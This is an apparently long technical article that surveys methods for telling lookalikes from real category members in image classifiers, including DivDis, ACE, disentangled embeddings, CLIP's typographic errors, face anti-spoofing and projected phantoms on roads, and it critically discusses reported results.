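| w_a | w_m | Real dog | Ordinary cloud | Dog-shaped cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
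| 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |

All three networks classify ordinary pictures perfectly, but the first classifies the cloud as a dog, the third doesn't, and the second favours neither answer. A million more photographs of real dogs would not help, because each one changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them at its initial value. A single picture of the cloud labelled "not a dog" would start to change that difference.

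Real networks start from pixels and have to learn to compute anything like a or m. They tend to learn whichever is easier, and training on ordinary photographs never penalises this. In medicine, for example, one collection of chest X-rays included many patients with a collapsed lung who already had a thin drain in place to treat it, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. It would then do worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

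### Diversify and Disambiguate

The X-ray example comes from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which proposes learning several rules that fit the labels and then choosing between them. The method, DivDis, needs a second set of pictures in which the cues don't always occur together, but most of these pictures don't need labels. For the cloud, the labelled set could contain real dogs and ordinary clouds, and the unlabelled set could also include dog-shaped clouds.

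DivDis trains one network with several heads. Every head must give the right label for the labelled pictures, but training also pushes the heads to differ on the unlabelled ones. The loss is

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i R(f_i)

L is the ordinary cross-entropy of head f_i on the labelled pictures. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

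I = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The sum runs over the possible pairs of answers x and y. If each of two heads predicts "dog" half the time, I is log 2, or 0.69, whether they always agree or always disagree, because either answer can be worked out from the other. I is zero when the answers are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because a head that reverses another's answers always disagrees with it but uses the same features.

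A head could also make I zero by giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture. The last term, R, discourages this by penalising a head whose overall mix of answers is far from an expected mix, such as the one in the labelled set.

In the second stage, the program finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right.

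Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They removed every mismatched picture from the labelled set, so a classifier could label that set perfectly using only the background. They then measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

| Method | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
|---|---|
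| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same, keeping the better one | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row matters most because it shows that choosing between two networks hardly helps if both have learned the same cue. Most of the gain must therefore have come from making the heads differ. In these tests, DivDis also did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128.

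Results on CelebA, a collection of faces, were much weaker. On the standard version, where the misleading cue is common but not universal, DivDis reached only 55.0% on the hardest group. The best competing method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it using labels for the misleading cue, but only 40.6% without those labels.

The independence requirement is a serious problem for lookalikes. Suppose that the unlabelled pictures are one third real dogs, one third dog lookalikes and one third other things. Two thirds look like dogs and one third are dogs, so if the properties were independent, one in nine of the pictures would show a dog that doesn't look like a dog, but none do. A pair of heads that predicted both properties perfectly would have a mutual information of 0.17, and training could lower it only by making some of their predictions wrong. Lee and colleagues didn't test this case.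 In Waterbirds, every combination can occur, since one can paste either kind of bird onto either background.

### Concept extrapolation

Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, developed a related method for what it calls concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context to a more general one.

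The company's test requires an algorithm to produce two image classifiers, one for the expression on a face and one for the word written on it. A lookalike also has two properties to classify, what it looks like and what it is. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" written on them and other faces always have "SAD". The unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* reports that the company's method scored 0.925 when the word and expression didn't match in only 10% of the unlabelled pictures. An algorithm that behaves mostly at random can score about 0.75, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. The face and the word are also in different parts of the picture, and one reader asked how the company would stop people from cropping one of them out. Cropping wouldn't separate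 the two properties of a dog-shaped cloud, because the dog shape and the cloud are in the same part of the picture.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) describe a later version of the method, called ACE. They use the term "mix rate" for the share of unlabelled pictures on which the concepts disagree. DivDis works best when the mix rate is about 50%. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents a related method, D-BAT, which trains networks to differ as much as possible on unfamiliar pictures. According to Daniels and colleagues, D-BAT works best when the concepts disagree on all of these pictures. ACE needs only a minimum for the mix rate.

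ACE trains two heads on the labelled pictures and then looks for unlabelled pictures on which they already differ. If the first head gives a dog-shaped cloud a 0.6 probability of being a dog and the second gives it 0.4, the probability that the first labels it a dog and the second doesn't is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. For a real dog that gets 0.95 from both heads, that probability is only 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. ACE ranks the pictures by this probability and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only the highest-ranked ones. The number of pictures it selects rises gradually during training until it reaches the minimum.

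The minimum has to be realistic. If it is 10% and there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures, ACE will make the heads disagree on 100 of them. With only 20 lookalikes in the set, at least 80 of those disagreements would be about something else.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image or text datasets, varying the mix rate from 10% to 100%. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%, but became less accurate as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. The researchers used the correct test labels to decide which head stood for which concept, so the scores apply only if a user later matches heads to concepts correctly. Several of them work for Aligned AI, which has applied for a patent on ACE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

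ACE seems better suited to lookalikes than DivDis because it doesn't require independence. Its basic version assumes equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, which would mean as many dogs that don't look like dogs as things that only look like dogs. But for their more realistic collections, Daniels and colleagues used another version, which takes the most likely disagreements of either kind. That version could in principle find a set in which all the disagreements were lookalikes. Nobody seems to have tried it on cow mugs or clouds.

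### Dependence on the unlabelled pictures

All these methods still need someone to collect lookalikes, though not to label them. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that such methods are very sensitive to the mix of unlabelled pictures, and can do much worse when that mix is far from what a particular method needs. Adding more heads did not solve this in practice.

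Pictures of dog-shaped clouds may also differ in other ways that the heads could learn. For instance, half of them might show sunsets, and one head might learn to separate orange skies from blue ones. As long as both heads label the real dogs and ordinary clouds correctly, the loss does not favour a split between looks and membership over a split between colours. ACE is vulnerable to this problem because it amplifies whatever difference the heads start with.

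*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train a varied set of networks without separate unlabelled pictures. This would be convenient, but it can't solve the problem in the example with w_a and w_m. Training pictures without lookalikes contain no information about how the networks should differ on lookalikes, even if the networks do end up different.

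*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that needs only a small number of unlabelled pictures and trains a classifier for the worst of a range of situations it might plausibly meet. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy by 38.9 percentage points on a version of Waterbirds and 49.5 on a version of CelebA. However, the method aims for a single classifier that ignores misleading cues, so if it worked perfectly on the snake-like shoe, the classifier would answer "shoe" and ignore the resemblance to a snake.

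### Finding out which head is which

When training has produced two heads without separate labels, a person has to find out which property each one detects, but this can take very little effort. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used ACE in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. ACE produced two possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by comparing two images. After that choice and some further training, the program got the coin in 71.7% of new levels with the coin in random places, compared with 59.1% for the standard program and 55.5% for simply moving right.

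Lee and colleagues also tried a way to choose between heads without labelling any new pictures. They trained two heads on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, then used a program to highlight the part of the image each head relied on. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person who knew the task was about vehicles could pick the second. This would help much less with the cloud, because both heads might highlight the same white shape.

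Labelling some of the pictures on which the heads disagree would be safer. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a toy example to explain why an ordinary network's uncertainty is a poor guide to which pictures people should label. A network that has learned a misleading cue can be wrong and highly confident on the pictures where the cue fails. If it recognises dogs only by their looks, it will classify the dog-shaped cloud as a dog with high confidence, and a program that asks people about pictures the network is uncertain about will skip it.

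If one head has learned resemblance and the other membership, a single picture of a dog-shaped cloud is enough to tell which is which, because a person can see that the cloud looks like a dog but isn't one. The picture can't confirm that the heads have learned these properties, since a head that detects orange skies might also give the right answer for that cloud. Testing the heads on other kinds of lookalikes, such as a dog-shaped cushion or a tree stump with a snout, would be a more convincing check.

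## Networks with separate parts for appearance and reality

A network with two output heads can predict both what a thing looks like and what it is, but both heads use the same embedding. A stricter design divides the embedding itself. If the embedding is a list of 512 numbers, for example, the first 256 might represent only appearance and the rest only category. The embeddings of a toy dog and a real dog would then match in the first half and differ in the second, and a program could search for anything that looks like a dog by comparing only the first halves.

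Researchers call an embedding disentangled if it represents what a thing looks like and what it is in separate parts. Each part must contain enough information to identify its own property, and it must stay the same when only the other property changes. Two heads on a shared embedding need only the first condition. The second is harder to meet because ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping information about one property out of the other's part.

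### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find the two parts in a large collection of unlabelled pictures without further assumptions.

A case with two numbers shows why. Suppose that every picture comes from two independent numbers, a for how much the thing looks like a dog and m for how close it is to being one, and that each follows the same bell curve around zero. Now define two other numbers:

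u = (a + m)/√2

v = (m − a)/√2

This only turns the axes by 45 degrees, so u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. The table shows both descriptions of the same two pictures.

| Picture | a | m | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dog | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Toy dog | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The two dogs differ only in m in the first description but in both numbers in the second, so neither number there represents looks alone. But both descriptions produce exactly the same collection of pictures, so more pictures can't show which one is right. Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of independent, continuous numbers has infinitely many such scrambled alternatives, whether or not the numbers follow a bell curve.

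The theorem doesn't strictly apply to dogs, because looks and membership aren't independent and membership is usually yes-or-no. The researchers expect a similar result to hold for numbers that depend on each other. They also point out that real pictures may have structure that a method with the right built-in assumptions could use.

To find out whether existing methods had such assumptions, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple pictures, such as coloured shapes. The models were variational autoencoders, networks that compress each picture into a few numbers and then rebuild it from them. They tested six methods, each with six strengths of its main setting and 50 random starting points. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. A later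 version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

### What pairs of pictures can add

Pairs of related pictures can supply the missing assumption. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, define content as whatever the two pictures in a pair always share, and style as whatever may change between them. They then consider a network g that minimises

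loss = average of |g(x) − g(x′)|² − H(g(x))

where x and x′ are the two pictures in a pair. The first term is small when the network gives both pictures nearly the same embedding. H is entropy, which here measures how widely the embeddings spread out over all pictures. Without it, the network could give every picture the same embedding and make the first term zero.

If the embedding depended on any part of the style, it would differ within some pairs, which would raise the first term. If it left out some of the content, it could not spread out as widely as possible. The best embedding therefore contains all the content and nothing else, though it may express the content in different numbers.

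The proof requires that a smooth, reversible process generates the pictures and that every combination of content and style is possible. Each aspect of style must also change in some pairs, and the builders must know how many numbers the content takes up.

The pairs determine what counts as content. If each pair shows a toy dog and a real dog of the same breed in the same pose, the shared part is what the dog looks like, and whether it is real becomes style. Training on such pairs would produce the appearance half of the embedding. The membership half needs pairs that agree on membership but differ in looks, such as a poodle with a Great Dane, and a toy dog with an ordinary cushion. The second pair is essential because a network that encoded doglike looks would give the toy and the cushion different embeddings, so training would discourage it from using those looks.

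The theorem doesn't guarantee that this second half would work. It requires every combination to be possible, so some dogs must not look like dogs at all. This is a weaker requirement than the independence DivDis needs, since such dogs could be very rare, but a real collection may contain none. The pairs also have to come from someone who knows which dogs are toys, so providing them is another way of labelling the dogs.

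Style can sometimes be predicted from the content part even when the split is perfect, which can make the split look like a failure. In tests on artificial data, von Kügelgen and colleagues tried to predict content and style from the content part and scored the predictions by R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for. Content scored at least 0.98 throughout. Style scored 0.07 when all the numbers were independent and every style number could change in every pair, but 0.80 when style partly depended on content. The content part still matched the content one to one, but knowing the content was enough to guess the style well. Similarly, an embedding that contained only doglike looks would usually be enough to tell whether a thing in an ordinary photograph was a dog, because most things that look like dogs are dogs, though the guess would be wrong for the toy.

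In practice, the two pictures in a pair are usually altered copies of the same photograph. Both copies show the same toy dog, so training on them doesn't separate how the dog looks from the fact that it is a toy, and it may discard evidence of both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested common alterations on computer-rendered objects, including a teapot, a cow and a horse. R² for the object's colour was 0.87 after training on pairs with different crops, but 0.10 after training on pairs with distorted colours. Training with distorted colours encourages a network to discard information about colour, even though bright pink fur is good evidence that a dog is a toy.

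### Removing the difference between photographs and drawings

Builders can also train a network to remove a chosen property from its embedding. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to do this for networks that learn from labelled pictures of one kind, or domain, such as photographs of animals, and must then work on unlabelled pictures of another, such as drawings of animals.

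The network has three parts. A feature extractor computes the embedding, a label predictor uses it to name the animal, and a domain classifier uses it to decide whether the picture is a photograph or a drawing. The domain classifier learns to make as few mistakes as possible. The other two parts learn to minimise

loss = label loss − λ × domain loss

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Because of the minus sign, the extractor's loss falls when the domain classifier does worse.

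Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the embedding forward unchanged but multiplies the corrections sent back during training by −1. The extractor therefore learns to respond less to pencil lines if a stronger response would help the domain classifier. When this works completely, the domain classifier can do no better than chance.

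The researchers ran a simple test with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The first domain was the original arrangement, and the second was the same arrangement rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network trained on labels for the first domain misclassified some of the rotated points, while the domain-adversarial network classified every point in both domains correctly.

This training suits a rule like ImageNet-R's, which counts a drawn dog as a dog. It could also help with resemblance, since a pencil drawing can look as much like a dog as a photograph does. But if only living dogs count, the pencil lines are the evidence that the drawing isn't a dog, and the training removes them.

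Making the embeddings of photographs and drawings statistically identical can force a membership head to make errors. Suppose training has done this, half of the photographs show living dogs, and none of the drawings do. Any membership head must then output "dog" for the same share, q, of the photographs as of the drawings. Its error rate is at least |0.5 − q| on the photographs and exactly q on the drawings, so the two rates add up to at least 0.5. A head that labelled every photograph correctly would also label half of the drawings "dog".

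Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general lower bound of this kind for domains with different shares of each label. They also gave an example in which the shares are equal and the method still fails. One domain contains numbers from −1 to 0, with label 1 for those above −0.5. The other contains numbers from 1 to 2, with label 1 for those below 1.5. A classifier that gives label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain.

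Suppose a transformation adds 1 to every number in the first domain and subtracts 1 from every number in the second. Both domains then run from 0 to 1 and are impossible to tell apart, but every value has opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier's error rates on them add up to 1. The transformation made the domains match by destroying the information that the labels depended on.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods of this type "fundamentally flawed" when the shares of labels differ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) stresses that the label must remain predictable from the embedding. This can fail when the network gives different inputs the same embedding.

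Builders of a divided embedding could avoid the problem by connecting the reversal layer only to the appearance half, letting the membership half keep information about the pencil lines. This wouldn't help with the dog-shaped cloud, because pictures of the cloud and of a real dog are both photographs. Removing the relevant difference would require a domain classifier that distinguishes real dogs from lookalikes, and training it would require labelled lookalikes.

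### A written word and the object it is on

Researchers have had more success separating objects from written words in CLIP. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that a paper label with "iPod" written on it could make CLIP identify an apple as an iPod. The problem is similar to that of lookalikes because one picture gives evidence for two answers, although the word doesn't look like an iPod.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first investigated whether CLIP reads words separately from recognising objects, and found mixed evidence. Using only image embeddings, CLIP matched 15.6% of photographs of scenes to a picture of the right word, such as "playground", compared with about 0.3% by chance, so it does link written words to their meanings. But it could also match pictures of meaningless strings of letters to the same strings as text.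 It picked the right string out of 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real words, so much of its reading doesn't depend on meaning.

The researchers then tried to extract two smaller embeddings from CLIP's 512 numbers, one for reading and one for objects. Each new embedding is

h′ = W h

where h is CLIP's embedding and W is a table of weights learned in training. CLIP itself stays unchanged. The training material consisted of ImageNet photographs, the same photographs with random words printed on them by a computer, and pictures of the words alone. For the object part, training brought together embeddings of pictures that showed the same object, with or without a word, and pushed apart some that matched only in their words. For the reading part, it did the reverse.

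They also penalised W for departing from an orthogonal matrix, so that it would select some directions in CLIP's embedding without stretching or distorting them. Without this penalty, the object part's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell to 12.9%.

| Test | Original CLIP (512 numbers) | Reading part (64 numbers) | Object part (256 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
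| The same, with a random word printed on it | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Matching a picture of a real word to its text | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |

The part that reads text and the part that recognises objects can each hardly do the other's task. To represent a toy dog, a network would need a similar division between what the object looks like and what it is. The researchers also tested the object part on 180 photographs of 20 objects carrying misleading handwritten or printed labels. It named the object correctly in 77.2% of them, compared with 49.4% for the original CLIP, even though the training pictures contained only words added by computer. However, its accuracy on photographs without any added words fell by about six percentage points.

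Separating printed words was relatively easy because a computer can add any word to any photograph without changing the rest of the picture. The versions with and without the word form the kind of pair that von Kügelgen and colleagues describe. Nobody can make a real dog in a photograph look like a toy in the same way. The dog would need seams and different fur and eyes, and some of those changes would also affect how much it looked like a dog.

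Misleading words remain a problem for newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which such words lowered accuracy by 26% on average. It also describes research that traced the problem to specialised attention heads in CLIP's later layers, which pass information about written text into the final embedding. *Dyslexify* (2025) presents a defence that works on these heads without further gradient-based training. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that Dyslexify's way of finding the heads becomes less reliable in deeper models, and presents a method that finds them without labelled examples.

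### A live face or a photograph of one

Face anti-spoofing is the task of distinguishing a live face from a printed photo, a screen or a mask. A phone that unlocks by face recognition needs to do this because a good photograph of its owner looks just like the owner.

The simplest approach is to train a network on pictures labelled "live" and "spoof". Liu, Jourabloo and Liu (2018) argue in *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing* that such a network may learn any cue that happens to separate the two groups, such as the edge of a screen, and then fail when that cue is absent. They instead trained a network to predict two things that should differ between a live face and a copy on paper or a screen.

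Depth and pulse distinguish a live face from a spoof, such as a printed photo. A live face has a nose that is closer to the camera than the cheeks, while a sheet of paper is flat. The pulse is detectable because blood flow slightly changes the colour of living skin. For a live face, the training targets were a map of its depth and a record of the person's pulse. For a spoof, both targets were zero everywhere.

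The network processes a short video in four steps:

1. A CNN turns each frame into a 32-by-32 map of predicted depth and a separate map of features.
2. The program blanks out features where the predicted depth is below 0.1. It then uses a 3D model of the face to line up the rest, so that a given position always corresponds to the same part of the face.
3. A recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, reads the aligned features. It outputs 50 numbers for the strength of the pulse at different frequencies.
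4. The program combines the last depth map D with the pulse numbers f in a single score, and a low score indicates a spoof.

The score is

score = |f|² + 0.015 |D|²

where each term adds up the squares of the predicted numbers. Suppose that a live face covers 400 of the 1,024 cells in the depth map and has a depth of 0.5 in each. The squares add up to 100, which contributes 1.5 to the score. The training targets for a live pulse have squares that add up to 1, so a perfect prediction would bring the score to 2.5. A perfectly recognised print would score 0.

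To test the value of these targets, Liu and colleagues trained networks on videos of 20 people and tested them on a different dataset. The table shows how often each network made correct detections when the researchers limited false detections to 1% or 10%.

| Training targets | 1% false detections | 10% false detections |
|---|---|---|
| "Live" or "spoof" only | 8.5% | 71.4% |
| Depth | 40.2% | 78.5% |
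| Depth and pulse | 45.8% | 81.0% |

Depth helped a lot under the stricter limit, and adding the pulse helped a little more. But the version with both targets did slightly worse than depth alone when it lacked the step that aligns the features.

These outputs aren't measurements of depth or pulse. The depth targets came from fitting a 3D face model to ordinary video frames, not from a depth sensor. When the camera sees a print, the network has to infer that it is flat from signs such as lost skin detail, distorted colour or reflections. The researchers call the result "pseudo-depth". Most of their experiments used only five frames at a time. At 30 frames per second, five consecutive frames last a sixth of a second, much less than a heartbeat. A replayed video can also contain the colour changes of the original person's pulse. The "pulse" output is therefore probably another judgment about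 whether the skin looks live.

Depth caused most of the remaining mistakes. In one test with 31 errors, using only the depth map would have given the wrong answer in 29 cases, and using only the pulse would have done so in 13. Eleven cases fall in both groups.

The network also performed much better when the test spoofs were similar to the ones it was trained on. When the researchers trained it on three display devices and tested it on a fourth, the average of its two error rates was 0.57%. When they trained it on prints and tested it on screens, or the reverse, the average was 8.31%.

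The network performed much worse when it was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Researchers usually report the half total error rate, which is the average of the share of spoofs a system accepts and the share of live faces it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The network reached 27.6% when trained on CASIA-MFSD and tested on Replay-Attack, and 28.4% when the two were swapped. These were the lowest error rates in the comparison, but they are far too high for a phone lock.

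Current systems do much better in a similar test. Researchers now usually train on three of four standard datasets and test on the fourth, repeating this for each dataset (*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, 2026). *DIME* (2026) reports an average error of 5.43%, compared with 5.72% for the best earlier specialised method and 15% to 17% for most general-purpose vision encoders. It sets the thresholds for its own models without using the test dataset, so the result is a fairer guide to performance on unfamiliar pictures. *DBCF* (2026) reports an average error of 3.71% for a system that combines two networks. One of those networks, used alone, had an error of 2.67% on one dataset and 17.14% on another, so a low error on one unfamiliar dataset is only weak evidence of a low error on another.

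The improvement since 2018 is real but hard to measure, because the older test used only one dataset for training. The four standard datasets also date from 2012 to 2017 and contain only prints and replayed videos. Some replays in Replay-Attack used an iPhone 3GS. An average error near 4% or 5% on these datasets may understate the error for replays on modern screens, and it does not measure performance on masks.

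### A person or a picture projected on the road

Driver-assistance systems face a related problem when a projector casts a picture of a pedestrian or a road sign onto a surface. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) call these pictures phantoms. They describe an additional detector that classifies each pedestrian or sign found by an ordinary object detector as real or phantom. Their first version used the object's surroundings, its surface and the light it reflects. Its AUC was 0.99, meaning it would rate a random real object as more likely to be real than a random phantom 99% of the time.

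The patent text *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* describes a later design that adds depth. It has four neural networks, one each for context, surface, light and depth. The table shows what each network might be able to use.

| Aspect | Real object | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Fits its surroundings | May be in an odd place |
| Surface | Clothing, skin or painted metal | Asphalt or brick shows through |
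| Light | Lit like the things around it | Adds its own light to the surface |
| Depth | Stands apart from the background | As far away as the surface behind it |

A fifth network combines the other four by reading their internal activations, which can contain more information than their final outputs. This could matter because the same evidence means different things for different objects. For example, flatness is suspicious in a pedestrian but normal in a road sign.

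The ordinary object detector identifies what something looks like, and the other networks detect evidence that it isn't really there. Keeping both results gives the answer "looks like a pedestrian but is a projection." Unlike the halves of a disentangled embedding, these networks don't separate appearance from category membership. The method is practical, but it works because the builders knew in advance which kind of lookalike to expect. Checking whether asphalt shows through a picture, for example, wouldn't help decide whether a cow-shaped mug is a cow.

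A system may have the right sensor and still not use it. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University (2020) reported that cars treated flat projections as real even though depth sensors existed, and attributed this to a "better safe than sorry" policy. If a camera detects a pedestrian and a depth sensor doesn't, braking for a phantom may seem less dangerous than ignoring a person. A phone lock has the opposite priority, rejecting doubtful input because the owner can try again.

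### When one picture is enough

A network computes its answers from pixels, so it must treat two identical pictures the same way, however its builders divide the embedding. A good enough printed photograph of a dog, filling the camera's view, could produce the same picture as the living dog. A single picture can show whether an object belongs to a category only if it contains something that a real member of the category wouldn't produce.

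The dog-shaped cloud usually meets this condition, because its edge and surface visibly look like a cloud's. A cow-shaped mug with its handle in view, a pencil drawing, and an apple with an "iPod" label on it also meet it. The snake-like shoe meets it if its laces or sole are visible, but may not if the photograph shows only the patterned part in the grass. Better training could help with the images that meet the condition, because they already contain the evidence.

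Other cases are uncertain from a single picture, and a different kind of evidence would be more reliable.

| Thing | Why one picture may fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp print of a face | Paper grain and edges may not be visible | Measured depth, or views from two positions |
| Video of a face on a screen | It can show movement and a pulse | Measured depth |
| Lifelike mask | It has the depth of a face | A pulse measured over several seconds |
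| Pedestrian projected on a road | The road's texture may be hard to see at a distance | Measured depth, or views from a moving car |
| Stuffed dog with real fur | Its shape and surface are those of a dog | Movement over time, or a heat camera |

Two views can reveal depth because near things shift more than distant ones when the camera moves. On a flat print of a face, the nose and cheeks shift together. A moving camera can therefore sometimes replace a depth sensor, but a network that estimates depth from one frame cannot, because its only input is the print's appearance.

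For some rules, better cameras don't help either. A raccoon altered to look like a skunk has the depth, movement and warmth of a living animal, so proving what it is might require a genetic test. A metal stop sign put up without permission may be physically identical to an official one, so a car would need a map or a record of authorised signs to tell them apart.

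## Using image generation to measure resemblance

We can also measure how much a cloud looks like a dog by how much its picture would have to change to show a dog. A dog-shaped cloud might need only some shading for the eyes and legs, while an ordinary cloud would need a new outline. An image generator can make these changes without having been trained on images labelled as lookalikes.

### Turning clouds into animals

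Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026), in *Diamonds in the Sky*, used this idea to predict which animals people see in clouds. Their program processes a photograph of the sky in five steps:

1. A segmentation program divides the photograph into regions and keeps the five largest, which are usually clouds.
2. A diffusion model redraws each cloud nine times, as a bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear and giraffe.
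3. OneFormer, a network that recognises and outlines objects, looks for the intended animal in each new picture. The program discards the picture if OneFormer doesn't find the animal or if the animal fills less than half of the cloud.
4. The program blends the redrawn cloud with the original and picks the blend closest to the original in which OneFormer still gives the animal a score above 0.8.
5. It accepts this blend only if its structural similarity to the original is above 0.7. This measure compares local patterns of brightness and equals 1 for identical pictures.

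In the second step, the diffusion model predicts the noise in a noisy picture, helped by a text that describes the picture. To turn a cloud into a horse, the program gets one prediction with the text "a horse" and another with "a cloud". The difference between them indicates what would have to change. The program then adjusts the picture over 200 steps to reduce

loss = |mask ⊙ (ε(z, "a horse") − ε(z, "a cloud"))|²

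Here z is a noisy version of the picture, ε is the predicted noise, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask is 1 inside the cloud and 0 outside it. A difference of 0.4 between the two predictions adds 0.16 to the loss at a point in the cloud and nothing at a point in the sky, so differences in the sky don't cause the program to change it. Without the mask, one attempt to draw a sheep produced two sheep, and the drawing extended past the cloud's edge. Cutting off the excess afterwards ruined the sheep's shape.

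Horovicz and colleagues collected 50 photographs of the sky, which gave 250 cloud segments and 2,250 redrawn pictures. OneFormer recognised the intended animal in 270 of the pictures, and 60 passed every test. These 60 came from only 23 segments, so the program found no animal in most clouds.

CLIP and OneFormer found no animals in any of the original clouds. The pictures contain no animals, so this is the right answer about category membership, although the researchers call it a failure. The networks may still have had information about the resemblance, but we can't tell because the paper doesn't report the scores that the animal labels received.

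### Agreement with viewers

To compare the predictions with what people see, the researchers showed viewers individual clouds and asked them to select any of the nine animals they saw. They collected 304 responses, each counting as nine yes-or-no judgments.

| | Viewer saw the animal | Viewer did not | Share who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program predicted the animal | 49 | 407 | 10.7% |
| Program did not | 129 | 2,151 | 5.7% |

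People were nearly twice as likely to see an animal if the program had predicted it, but about nine times out of ten they did not see the predicted animal. The program predicted only 49 of the 178 animals that people saw, or 28%. A program that flips a fair coin for each animal would predict about half of them, though the paper gives 7%. The F1 score combines the share of seen animals that were predicted with the share of predictions that were correct. The program scored 0.16 and a fair coin would score about 0.12, so the program's advantage is small.

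Viewers then watched short videos in which the cloud changed into each predicted animal and back. When they looked at the original cloud again, they saw the predicted animals 30% of the time. This is good evidence that a hint can make people notice a resemblance. But it is not a good test of the predictions, because the viewers had just watched the cloud become each animal.

People also disagree about which animals they see in clouds, so no program could match everyone's answers. Even a program that was given the survey answers and predicted every animal that enough viewers had seen would reach an F1 of at most 0.45.

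### The smallest edit

The cloud program only accepts or rejects each animal, but the same idea could give a graded measure. Resemblance to a category would depend on the size of the smallest edit that makes the label true:

edit_k(x) = the smallest d(x, x′) for which x′ shows a k

where x is the original picture, x′ is an edited one and d measures the difference between them. A smaller edit means a closer resemblance. Membership is a separate judgment that a classifier makes about the unedited picture. The table gives invented values, with d defined as one minus the structural similarity.

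| Picture | Smallest edit to "dog" | Label before editing |
|---|---|---|
| Real dog | 0 | Dog |
| Dog-shaped cloud | 0.15 | Cloud |
| Ordinary cloud | 0.55 | Cloud |

This gives both answers, which a single label can't do. With Horovicz and colleagues' threshold of 0.7, which allows edits smaller than 0.3, the program would accept the second picture as a dog lookalike and reject the third.

The edits must change what people see. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* that changes too faint for people to notice can fool ordinary classifiers. If any change to the pixels counted, the smallest edit that made a classifier answer "dog" might be invisible, whatever the picture looked like. Using a diffusion model to make the edits and a different network to judge them reduces this risk.

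The program also finds only an upper limit on the smallest edit. It tries one redrawn picture per animal and blends it with the original in a fixed way, so it may miss a smaller change that would have worked. The result also depends on the choice of d. If d compares brightness, turning a cloud into a white sheep will probably count as a smaller change than turning it into a brown bear, even if the cloud has the outline of a bear.

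Another weakness is that everything the classifier accepts as a dog gets an edit of zero, so the measure doesn't distinguish a typical dog from one that looks like a mop. A plush dog that the classifier mistakes for a real one also gets zero, which doesn't show how closely it resembles a dog. A direct test would check whether more people see an animal when the edit is smaller, but Horovicz and colleagues don't report one.

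### Classifying with an image generator

Image generators can also classify a picture without editing it. An ordinary classifier goes straight from the picture to the label. A generative classifier asks how probable the picture would be under each label and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(k | x) = p(k) p(x | k) / Σ_j p(j) p(x | j)

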